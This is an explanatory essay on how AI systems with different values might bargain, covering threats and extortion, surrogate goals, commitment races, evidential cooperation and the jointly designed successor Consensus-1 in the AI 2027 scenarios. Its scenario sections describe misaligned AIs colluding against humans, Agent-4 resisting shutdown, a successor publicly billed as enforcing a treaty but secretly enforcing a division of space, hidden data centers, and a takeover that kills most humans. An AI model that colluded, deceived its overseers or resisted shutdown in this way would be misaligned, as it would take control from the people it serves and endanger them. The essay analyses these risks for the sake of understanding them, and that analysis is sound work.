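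Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. When there is one resource that both sides value linearly, it is roughly the average of two outcomes. In one, the paperclip AI has the initiative and takes as much as it can while leaving the thumbtack AI no worse off than its fallback. In the other, the roles are reversed. With the threat point at (0.35, 0.2), the paperclip AI gets 0.8 when it has the initiative and 0.35 when it doesn't. The average is 0.575, the same as under Nash's solution.

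ROSE helps more against horrible threats. When the other party dreads suffering and the threat point is (0.35, −0.2), the most the paperclip AI can extract is the whole resource, so ROSE gives it the average, (1 + 0.35)/2 = 0.675, compared with 0.775 under Nash's solution. If the threatened suffering were ten times worse, ROSE would still give the paperclip AI 0.675, while Nash's solution would give it everything. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the threatener under this rule, but the benefit depends on what the threatener could gain, not on how much the victim would suffer. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties would have to bargain over which one to choose.

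The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has suggested fixing the disagreement point in advance, so no participant can move it by threatening another. Kosoy's proposal is for one AI that serves many people, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies, which Kosoy expects if nobody builds an aligned AI. Everyone is therefore guaranteed an outcome at least as good as death.

That guarantee is weak for someone whom millions of people would like to see suffer. Kosoy therefore prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to Nash's here, and has also proposed two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI treats each person's wishes about other people's experiences as if they were already satisfied. The result becomes the disagreement point for the second round, which uses everyone's real preferences, so other people's spite can no longer leave anyone with an outcome as bad as death.

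Other participants in the discussion found two further problems. People could rule out acceptable outcomes by falsely claiming that they are worse than death, and if enough people did this, there might be no acceptable outcome left. Someone who sincerely prefers that everyone die would have the same effect, so the designers would need a rule to exclude such people, and nobody has found one yet.

A fixed disagreement point works in Kosoy's setting because the AI's designers can impose it. Two AIs with their own fleets would have to accept it voluntarily, as they would ROSE. An AI that expects 0.575 from making a threat has little reason to adopt a rule that gives it 0.5, unless it fears being threatened itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that most agents will favour measures against extortion as long as they don't know which side of it they will be on. The two AIs no longer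 have that uncertainty once the paperclip AI has a button and the thumbtack AI doesn't.

### Leaving the threat in place but removing the damage

Another approach accepts that threats will work and tries to make them harmless when they are carried out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a case where an AI agent runs Bob's business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. He makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

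The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. It belongs to a wider class called safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes another, in which the parties bargain exactly as before but, if they fail to agree, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

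For a surrogate goal to work, Alice has to believe that the agent responds to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without access to the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

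These methods don't change who gets what. DiGiovanni counts this as a strength, because neither side has to give up bargaining power or agree on what is fair. It also means that the paperclip AI still gets 0.575 in the merger.

The parties might not adopt safe Pareto improvements, for several reasons. If failed bargaining does less harm, each side may be tempted to demand more. An AI that expects this of its rival will take part only if it can verify that its rival's demands haven't gone up. The two sides may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which to use. Human developers' decisions could also rule them out. DiGiovanni gives the example of a sensible-sounding rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. Under that rule, an AI could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed all the humans.

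### Threat or hard bargaining?

Both the policy of refusal and the rules against threats require a way to recognize a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as trade. Alice and Bob both do better if he pays her and she leaves the button alone, just as a buyer and a seller both do better if they agree on a price. The essay distinguishes the two by comparing each with a default, perhaps what each party would do if it were simply pursuing its own interests. Trade makes both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to make one side worse off.

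But people disagree about the default. A comment on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues that the default depends on what we expect of each other. Asking for money in return for food is normally fine, but it becomes extortion when the buyers are starving and the seller ought to give them the food. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the similar case of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion if the default is for egoists to walk past, yet most people have reason to support it.

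Iron and tin raise the same difficulty. Suppose the paperclip AI owns all the tin. If it says that without a deal it will make paperclips from the tin, it is bargaining, because it would do that anyway. If it says it will throw the tin into a star, it is making a threat. If it says it will leave the tin in the ground, it might be saving the tin for later or withholding it to pressure the thumbtack AI. Telling which requires knowing its plans, and it has good reason to misrepresent them.

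### How talks fail

The AIs in Nash's model never have to carry out their threats, and the LessWrong commenter also expected rational AIs to avoid war and divide what it would have destroyed. But DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents who are unsure about each other may still find it worth risking conflict.

For example, suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI again have 100 tonnes of metal, and a war would destroy 20. The paperclip AI is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance, and only it knows which. It expects 64 tonnes from a war if it is strong and 32 if it is weak. The thumbtack AI makes a final offer. If it offers 64 tonnes, it always gets peace and keeps 36. If it offers just over 32, a weak opponent accepts and the thumbtack AI keeps nearly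 68, but a strong opponent fights and the thumbtack AI expects only 0.2 × 80 = 16. The low offer gives it about 42 tonnes on average, so it makes that offer, and war follows half the time.

A strong paperclip AI could try to prove its strength, but showing a secret weapon to a rival may make the weapon useless. The LessWrong commenter proposed that the two sides agree on a procedure for checking the claim and commit to granting the AI a larger share if it proves true. Others replied that even revealing that the weapon exists gives the rival some information, and that a weak party might fake its strength. A neutral system that could inspect both sides and control all the relevant resources would solve this, but the two sides would have to complete most of a merger to build it.

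Conflict can arise even if the parties know each other's preferences. In Wolitzky (2022), *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, one player claims some resources, and the other sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. In the model, there is always some chance of conflict, which grows as the observation gets noisier. Two AIs spread over many star systems might each find it hard to see exactly what the other has taken.

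The parties may also commit too early. Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whenever they expect it to work, and they give in to credible threats. The first to commit can therefore dictate terms to the other, so both want to commit as soon as possible, before they have thought things through. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

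In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a short while, and each then modifies itself to punish anyone who tries to bully it. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, and the other to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war. In the iron and tin case, the two solutions differ by only about 0.1 paperclips and 0.2 thumbtacks. In an even simpler case from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two AIs each build a successor that is bound to demand 60 percent of a resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same.

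Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligences may not avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early affects them before they are wise enough to resist it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that AIs may not become good at bargaining just because their other abilities improve. An AI could make its commitments conditional, for instance by promising to back down if the other side has committed too. DiGiovanni thinks this would avoid the crudest mistakes but still leave each side with a reason to make its decisions depend less on the other's. However, Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

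Even successful talks can waste resources if the parties arm themselves beforehand. In the button example, the paperclip AI would spend up to 0.075 of the resource on its button. If each AI spends 0.05 on a button, they have 0.9 left to divide and get 0.45 each. They have lost half of what the deal was going to save, without either attacking the other. The LessWrong commenter expected AIs to avoid this by bargaining over the buttons they could have built. That might work if each could verify what the other was able to build and how much of the resource it would take. Otherwise, a finished button is far more convincing than a claim to be able to build one.

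### What threats do to a compromise

In their essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that threats could remove most of the value of a future built on trade between parties with different values, or even make it worse than extinction. Suppose 99 percent of all resources go to things a person values, and 1 percent go to carrying out threats against that person's values. If each unit of resources spent on threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent on the good things does good, the total value by that person's standards is slightly below zero.

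How much damage threats do therefore depends on which moral view is correct. Forethought assumes that carried-out threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources, and asks whether the future would still achieve most of the value it could have:

- If there is a ceiling on value, goods and bads count towards a single total, and bads don't weigh much more than goods, it probably would.
- If there is a ceiling but bads weigh heavily, it probably wouldn't.
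- If there is a ceiling but goods and bads have separate totals, both may reach their limits, so the result is zero at best. With no limit on bads, it is probably negative.
- If there is no ceiling, the outcome is uncertain when bads don't weigh heavily and probably poor when they do.

If nobody carried out threats, only views without a ceiling would remain a problem, because they are hard to satisfy by compromise anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing such threats is worth considerable effort and sacrifice. They doubt that a legal system against threats would necessarily be stable or acceptable to everyone. They also say they haven't studied the subject closely and that little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

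A merger removes part of this danger. A successor that gives both parents' goals a positive weight has no reason to destroy what either values, so the parents' threats against each other end when it takes over. It could still threaten parties outside the merger, as two AIs threaten a third in one of the published scenarios below. It would also keep to the terms its parents agreed on, including any that one extorted from the other.

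## Oesterheld's compromise among distant agents: weights without power

Oesterheld argued in 2017 that distant agents who reason alike should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, even though they will never meet. These agents live in separate universes, or in parts of one universe too far apart for any signal to cross, so they can't fight, trade, sign a contract or extort anything from each other. The idea is now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", or ECL.

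Oesterheld's compromise starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think in similar ways must each answer C or D without consulting the others. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C. If everyone answers D for this reason, each gets $5, but if everyone answers C, each gets $38. Hofstadter argues for C on the grounds that a player who chooses it has good evidence that the others, who think the same way, are choosing it too. The whole compromise depends on treating this evidence as a reason to choose C, which causal decision theory does not do because it counts only what a choice brings about.

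### Why everyone should use the same sum

In this version of the example, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI are in separate universes, each with one unit of iron and one of tin, and each AI cares about its product in both universes. As before, a unit of iron makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a unit of tin makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If each AI makes only its own product, they produce 3 paperclips and 3 thumbtacks in total. If both use iron for paperclips and tin for thumbtacks, they produce 4 of each.

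Suppose each of two AIs can give up 1 unit at home to give the other 2, and whatever one does, the other is 80 percent likely to do the same. Helping then raises an AI's chance of receiving help from 20 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units, more than the 1 unit it gives up. In general, helping is worthwhile if the help received is worth more than what the AI gives up divided by that increase in probability. Here the help must be worth more than 1/0.6 = 5/3 units, and it is worth 2.

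AIs that cooperate but still favor their own products can lose the gains from cooperating. If each puts a weight of 0.7 on its own product, it will make that product even from the wrong metal, as in the earlier iron and tin case, and they again end up with only 3 of each. Any agent that favors its own values will pass up some chances to help another agent slightly more than it would hurt itself. Agents that reason alike pass up the same kind of chance, so they all lose. Oesterheld had no formal proof that only a shared sum captures all the gains. Treutlein's result about differently weighted sums later supplied one, for frontiers without kinks and for values that add up across universes.

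Harsanyi's theorem is the reason the shared rule should be a weighted sum. If everyone's values add up across universes, each agent can maximize the sum in its own universe without knowing what the others are doing. An agent that wants at least one proof of some theorem to exist somewhere can't do this, because whether it should look for the proof depends on whether anyone else is looking.

### Why armies and threats drop out

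A civilization can't invade a place it can't reach, so its odds of winning a war don't affect what it would get without a compromise. It can't usefully threaten anyone either, because the target would never hear the threat and the civilization would never learn how the target responded.

The agents don't need to be able to repay each other. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who don't know their places in it. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can reward the person who helped them, but someone who gives has evidence that the person before them gives too. By the same reasoning, a powerful civilization that finds a primitive one has reason not to take its resources if there may be stronger civilizations that think as it does.

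Power matters again once the agents know their places. The first person in line has nobody before her to give her anything, so she keeps the money. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. Agents can avoid this by committing to a policy before they learn their places.

Treutlein is less sure that threats play no part in the compromise. Distant agents have to guess which compromise the others will choose. They might do this by imagining how negotiations would go, and the negotiations they imagine might include threats. Treutlein shows that a Nash bargain calculated from a threat point can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals.

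### What "equal weights" could mean

To weight the agents equally in an impartial sum, they first need a rule for putting their utility functions on one scale, because utility has no common unit. Economists call this normalization. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) compares several such rules. Range normalization sets each agent's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow credited this idea in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from a conversation. Variance normalization divides each utility function by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their average.

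Suppose a picky civilization and an easygoing one have preferences over four kinds of world, all equally likely to be on offer (the numbers are invented):

| World | Picky | Easygoing | Sum after range normalization | Sum after variance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.64 |
| X | 2 | 10 | 1.20 | 2.58 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both ranges are 10, so range normalization divides everything by 10, and X wins. The standard deviations are about 4.1 for the picky civilization and 4.8 for the easygoing one. Variance normalization therefore gives the picky civilization about 16 percent more weight, and W wins.

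Oesterheld objects to range normalization for much this reason. An agent that cares mainly about one rare outcome has little at stake in most decisions, so the sum nearly always favors an agent that sorts the world into good and bad. The rule also ignores what each side contributes. A millionaire who compromises with a beggar under this rule spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets almost nothing back. The rule also can't handle an agent whose utility has no upper limit, such as a paperclip maker with no maximum number of paperclips. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that one could just as well use another symmetrical rule, which sets the worst option at 0 and makes the values of all the options add up to 1. In the example, that rule picks W.

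Range normalization also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. If the picky civilization claims that X is worth 0 to it, the score of X drops to 1.00 and W wins. Voters who score candidates on a fixed scale have a similar reason to give each one either the top or the bottom score. Distant agents can't send each other false reports, but they could make their actual preferences more extreme. An agent that did this would have evidence that similar agents were doing it too, which removes much of the benefit.

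Under variance normalization, exaggerating increases an agent's standard deviation and so shrinks its whole utility function. This discourages exaggeration by an agent that doesn't know what the others want, but not by one that does. For example, the easygoing civilization could claim that W is worth 0 to it instead of 1, and X would win. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalization because, under suitable assumptions of ignorance, it gives everyone an equal say in the outcome.

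More seriously, the weights under variance normalization depend on how likely each option is. If W has a probability of 10 percent and the other three worlds have 30 percent each, the picky civilization's weight rises from 16 percent above the other's to 63 percent above it. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using a decision-maker's probabilities before seeing any evidence, and accept that comparing several people requires one fixed set of probabilities. Civilizations in different universes have no obvious way to agree on one.

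Treutlein objects that the rule can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his example, two players would each get 0 on their own, and the variance-normalized sum selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other. The example is extreme, because the second player can do nothing to bring the first above 0. But a rule that starts from the disagreement point would leave both players at 0.

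Oesterheld tentatively proposes choosing the weights so that every agent expects the same gain from the compromise. Comparing gains again requires a common unit, but a mistake about the unit now changes only how much each agent gains, not whether it gains. Such weights don't always exist. Suppose three people who value cake linearly have only strawberry and vanilla cake to divide. Unless there is a tie, maximizing any weighted sum of their utilities gives each flavor entirely to one person, so at least one person gets nothing.

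Treutlein prefers to pick the outcome first, using the Nash solution, and derive the weights from it. This needs no common unit and leaves nobody worse off. Distant agents are also likely to choose the Nash solution independently because it is so simple (and, on Earth at least, searches found over ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution). But it reintroduces the disagreement point, and so the question of what each civilization could achieve alone. Oesterheld likewise suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources behind each value system, so a civilization's wealth may affect its share even though its military power does not.

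### Fairness weights and power weights

Fairness weights describe what a compromise ought to be, while power weights predict what parties in contact would accept. In the iron and tin example, both kinds of normalization give the two AIs equal weights because their utility functions are mirror images. A successor with those weights makes 2 paperclips and 2 thumbtacks. But if the AIs share a universe and the paperclip AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, it expects more than 2 paperclips from fighting. It would therefore refuse the fair deal and hold out for something like the Nash solution.

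Fairness also has a practical use among distant agents. An agent that adopts a rule for its own advantage can't expect the agents harmed by that rule to adopt it too, so its choice is poor evidence that anyone will help it. Distant agents can't back an unfair offer with force, as neighbors can, so they have to rely on a rule that others would also choose.

Fairness weights can also suit selfish parties that don't yet know how strong they will be. In an example of Oesterheld's, two agents each direct some of a cake machine's output. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send one portion to itself or 1.2 portions to the other. If either flavor is equally likely, each agent averages 1.5 if both serve themselves and 2.2 if both maximize the equally weighted sum of their utilities. If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, maximizing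 the sum gives the strawberry lover nothing, so it regrets agreeing. Similarly, two factions could both favor fairness weights before they learn which of them would win a war, but the likely winner would not favor them afterward.

### When a civilization brings a power bargain with it

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI negotiated their merger with war as the alternative, and odds of 60-40 led to weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Their successor later joins Oesterheld's compromise. Because it has a single utility function, the other agents give it a single weight, of which 65 percent goes to paperclips and 35 percent to thumbtacks. However fair the wider compromise is, it preserves the ratio that the threat of war produced, including any advantage gained through extortion.

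The ratio need not carry over if the two AIs divided their resources and kept separate goals. Each could then join the compromise as a separate agent, and a rule that treated agents equally would give them equal weights. A rule that took resources into account would restore some of the stronger AI's advantage, because it holds more of them.

A party that makes concessions at home can also lose out a second time, when its successor compromises with a distant civilization. If that civilization wants only thumbtacks and the two compromise on equal terms, the combined weights are 0.325 for paperclips and 0.675 for thumbtacks, because the 35 percent that the paperclip AI gave up at home now counts as part of what its side wants. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would have a reason to prefer a partition, or to demand a higher weight before merging.

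Oesterheld's argument gives the agents a reason not to look at how a civilization got its values in order to correct for such histories. He would exclude only agents that don't cooperate in this way themselves, because an agent that looks for further grounds to exclude others has evidence that others are looking for grounds to exclude it. Refusing to help civilizations because their values came from conquest seems to exclude them on such a ground.

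Some of the unfairness would average out. If paperclip makers are the stronger side in half of all civilizations and thumbtack makers in the other half, their total weights are equal. But only differences due to luck average out this way. If some kinds of values make their holders better at gaining power wherever they arise, those values will have high weights in most civilizations and therefore in the compromise.

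### Who would take part

How much one agent's choice reveals about another's may depend on whether they share values. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, considers a huge number of agents on each of two sides, A and B. An agent that decides to compromise then has evidence that others with its own values will also compromise, and almost the whole cost comes from them. If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both exists whenever

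(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1

Here c_AB is how much an agent on side A thinks its choice raises the probability that an agent on side B cooperates, and c_AA is the same quantity for another agent on side A. Each side gains g from the other's help and loses l by helping. Neither the units of utility nor the number of agents on each side affects the answer, although the agents still have to choose among the possible deals.

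In the iron and tin example, each side gives up 1 unit to provide 2, so the second fraction is 4 and the first must exceed 1/4. If the sides are symmetrical, each AI's choice must reveal more than half as much about AIs with the other goal as about AIs with its own. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If the correlation across values were a tenth as strong, each side would have to provide more than 10 units for every unit it gave up. DiGiovanni doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide superintelligences either. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research, but according to its *Overview*, the subject is not currently a priority.

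Uncertainty about distant agents' values reduces the gains further. Treutlein models two value systems with square-root returns and finds that the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each assigns to a distant agent having the other's values, so halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly as the probability drops.

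Even agents that correlate strongly might not all join the same compromise. Finnveden describes a game in which two players can each press a button that costs the presser and a third player $1 each and gives the other presser $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can spend $1 to give each of them $1, which raises the total gain to $3. Leaving the first two with $2 each and the third with no loss would take $4, so the pair would rather cooperate without the third player. Treutlein proves that if values add up across universes, some compromise is always safe from such breakaway groups, provided each group expects the worst response that outsiders could choose while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. If outsiders would instead go back to serving themselves, there may be no such compromise, and distant agents could end up in several blocs,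 each maximizing its own weighted sum.

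## Consensus-1: a jointly designed successor in two published scenarios

Unlike distant agents, two AIs on the same planet can inspect each other's hardware. The fullest published accounts of how they might use this to build a merged successor are fictional scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In both of its endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had popularized the "values handshake" seven years earlier.

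AI 2027 is intended as a forecast and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. It compares predicting the strategy of AIs smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story is not evidence that such a deal would happen, but writing it required working out practical steps that bargaining theory leaves out.

### A merger of two misaligned AIs

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. It wants roughly to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and stay in operation, but it hasn't worked out which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals. It puts that question off and builds its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned somewhat differently. By 2028 the two AIs have agreed to support each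 other's interests against the humans, while both countries arm themselves on their AIs' advice.

In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which America and China will replace them with Consensus-1, whose official purpose is the flourishing of both countries and everyone else. In fact it inherits the values of the AIs it replaces, which didn't want to fight each other. In 2030 it kills almost all humans because they are in the way of its factories. By 2035 data centers, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth.

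Consensus-1 is close to the merger that Dai described in 2008, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give the weights or explain how the AIs chose them. *AI 2027* describes the Earth of 2035 as Agent-4's idea of utopia, and a footnote adds that the Chinese AI's goals also have a place in it, but that the details didn't seem important. Those details matter most for understanding which values survive a merger.

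The weights might not change the result much in this case. In the other ending, DeepCent-2 would ideally pursue interesting research tasks forever and colonize the stars for resources. If it wants the same in the race ending, a single laboratory could satisfy both parent systems, making it what Forethought calls a hybrid good. A wide range of weights would then lead to similar futures, which would not be the case if one system wanted paperclips and the other wanted thumbtacks.

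Agent-5's goal also suggests how AIs that can't spell out their own values might merge. The successor's utility function could refer to the parents, for example by giving a weight of 0.6 to whatever Agent-4 would want on reflection. The parties would still have to put both parents' wants on a common scale, and someone would have to preserve enough of Agent-4 to work out what it would want.

### Replacing the chips

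*AI 2027* divides the merger into two tasks. The first is to design a superintelligence that carries out the compromise. Nobody can do this today, but *AI 2027* expects it to be easy once we know how to align superintelligences, because a method that makes an AI follow a company's specification should also make it follow a treaty. The second task, which the scenario treats as trickier, is to replace both old AIs with the new one while each side checks that the other is really making the switch.

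Their solution is to replace the AIs gradually. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, and all of its adversary's infrastructure as well. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of hardware, and military strength depends only on hardware:

| Share replaced on each side | Hardware on the defector's side | Hardware against it |
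|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 110 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |
| 80% | 20 | 180 |

Defecting gets less attractive as the process goes on, and at every stage it is worse than going to war at the start. A party that preferred the deal to war therefore has no reason to break it halfway, unless it has learned something new. This holds for unequal parties too. If the United States starts with 200 units and China with 100, the United States would still have the larger force after replacing 20 percent of its chips, but its advantage would have shrunk from 200 against 100 to 160 against 140.

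Both sides can easily hide a few data centers. *AI 2027* treats this as tolerable because Consensus-1 will search for the hidden centers once it runs on most of a country's hardware.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, chip factories switch to making tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. The United States and China replace their chips at the same pace and finish at about the same time. If each country started with 100 units of military strength, and China had replaced half of its chips but the United States only a tenth, the United States could defect with 90 units against 110, while China would have 50 against 150. The parties can also replace the most important chips first. If the first 30 percent account for 60 percent of a country's military strength, an early defector has 40 units against 160 instead of 70 against 130.

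A LessWrong commenter had earlier proposed a similar merger in four steps, in the same exchange that produced the example of the button:

1. The AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the new one pursues their combined goals.

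The commenter argued that neither AI has to prove it is rational, because the two can design the process so that a deviation by either one helps the other. Another participant objected that one AI might only pretend to shut down, and added that almost every business deal involves some new form of cheating. By the fourth step, however, an AI that stays on has no resources left except those it has hidden.

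An older LessWrong discussion describes a safeguard for the third step. The parents could program the joint AI to carry out the compromise only if both hand over their resources. If only one does, the joint AI would act purely for that parent, so neither would lose anything by going first.

A half-installed Consensus-1 can also play the role of the trusted third party that Dai expected to be missing once only two blocs remained.

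But this arrangement fails if one of the AIs designing the successor has tampered with it. If Agent-5 had hidden a preference for its own goals in Consensus-1, every chip that China replaced would strengthen Agent-5. Dai expected that the parties could fairly easily check a new AI while building it. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, expects advanced AIs to worry more than *AI 2027* assumes about whether their direct successors will share their values. That worry should be at least as strong about a successor that a rival helped design.

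### What the handover costs

A merger avoids the recurring costs of trade, but the AIs have to build the successor and hand everything over to it. Dai didn't estimate the cost of doing this. A second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), suggests that it could be large. In that scenario, the AIs need almost a year to make enough chips for their own version of Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments enforce the truce by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared chips below 5 percent of the total, and the economy is in disarray.

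Governments couldn't rely on a shutdown like this for long. *AI 2027* estimates that a side that hid 5 percent of its computing power could do AI research about 5 percent as fast as before. That would hardly matter for a few months, but over many years the side better at smuggling and spying would pull ahead. The alternative is to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that checks what the chip is doing. Both sides would have to help design the boxes and supervise their installation.

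Gatlen also finds the deal between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiating would involve friction. Unequal power alone doesn't rule out a bargain, as the 90-10 case of iron and tin showed, but combined with friction it might. Suppose Agent-5 would win a war 95 percent of the time, and the war would destroy only 2 percent of all resources. The two AIs then have just 2 percent to gain from a deal, and if inspecting and replacing the chips uses up more than that, they won't make one. The race ending avoids this difficulty because both countries have built up huge arsenals by the time the AIs settle, so a war would presumably destroy far more.

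Humans could use similar checks without building a successor. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement under which all AI chips go to secure data centers that the United States and China can both audit. Because only a few companies can design such chips and only a few factories can make them, the two governments could order those firms to supply only licensed customers. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Agreements like these leave each side with its own AIs and goals, and people have to keep enforcing them, whereas Consensus-1 would enforce its agreement itself.

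### A Consensus-1 that divides space

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario starts from the same world as *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two close American rivals and has Agent-4 resist shutdown. By December 2027, three AIs hold real power. Elara-3 is aligned and works for the United States and its allies. Deep-2, which is misaligned, has great influence in China, and Agent-4 has gained a foothold in more than a dozen other countries.

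Agent-4 and Deep-2's predecessor have already formed what the scenario compares to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. Their values remain separate, and each AI would ideally cooperate for as long as that helps it and then seize power alone. They stay together because neither is ever able to seize power alone, and because each would probably end up powerless against the United States without the other.

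Deep-2 and Agent-4 care little about Earth, so they offer to leave it to Elara-3 if they can share the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get 25 percent each. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any government that hosts Agent-4.

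They then design a Consensus-1 of their own, publicly to enforce an arms-control treaty for AI and secretly to enforce the division of space. Unlike the successor of the same name in the race ending, it carries out a partition. It doesn't share Deep-2's goals, but it lets Deep-2 do as it likes with half of space and stops it from using more. In the decades that follow, the two misaligned AIs remake planets for their own purposes while humans settle other galaxies.

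The scenario's author compares this to a government, which people accept so that their neighbors can't steal from them. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. The agreement between the two scenarios means little, because the author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and two of that scenario's authors helped choose the events. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, finds the grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The scenario's author also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

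### Why the stronger side gets a quarter

The United States and Elara-3 would probably win an all-out conflict, yet they get much less than half of space. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and is risk-averse, like the humans it represents. It would rather have a small slice of the universe for certain than gamble on getting all of it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. They expect to become irrelevant if they only survive, and they value control of whole galaxies enough to risk destruction for it.

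The Nash solution shows how caution lowers a party's share. Let a bold party get a share x of space, with utility x. A cautious party gets the rest, with utility √(1−x). For the cautious party, a certain quarter of space is worth √0.25 = 0.5, exactly as much as a coin flip between all of space and none. Suppose that neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution then maximizes

x × √(1−x)

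The product is highest when 2(1−x) = x, so x = 2/3. The bold party gets two thirds of space and the cautious party one third.

At an even split, giving the bold party another 1 percent of the total space raises its utility by 2 percent, from 0.50 to 0.51. The cautious party loses 2 percent of its space, but its utility falls by only about 1 percent because of the square root, so the product of the two utilities rises. At 2/3 and 1/3, the same transfer would raise one utility and lower the other by about 1.5 percent each, so the product would no longer rise. The cautious party has the smaller share but the larger implied weight, about 0.54 compared with 0.46 for the bold party.

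In the scenario, the alternative to a deal is war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and the winner would take what remains. The Nash solution then gives the cautious party these shares:

| Cautious party's chance of winning | Its share if it were risk-neutral | Its share with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 58% | 47% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% |

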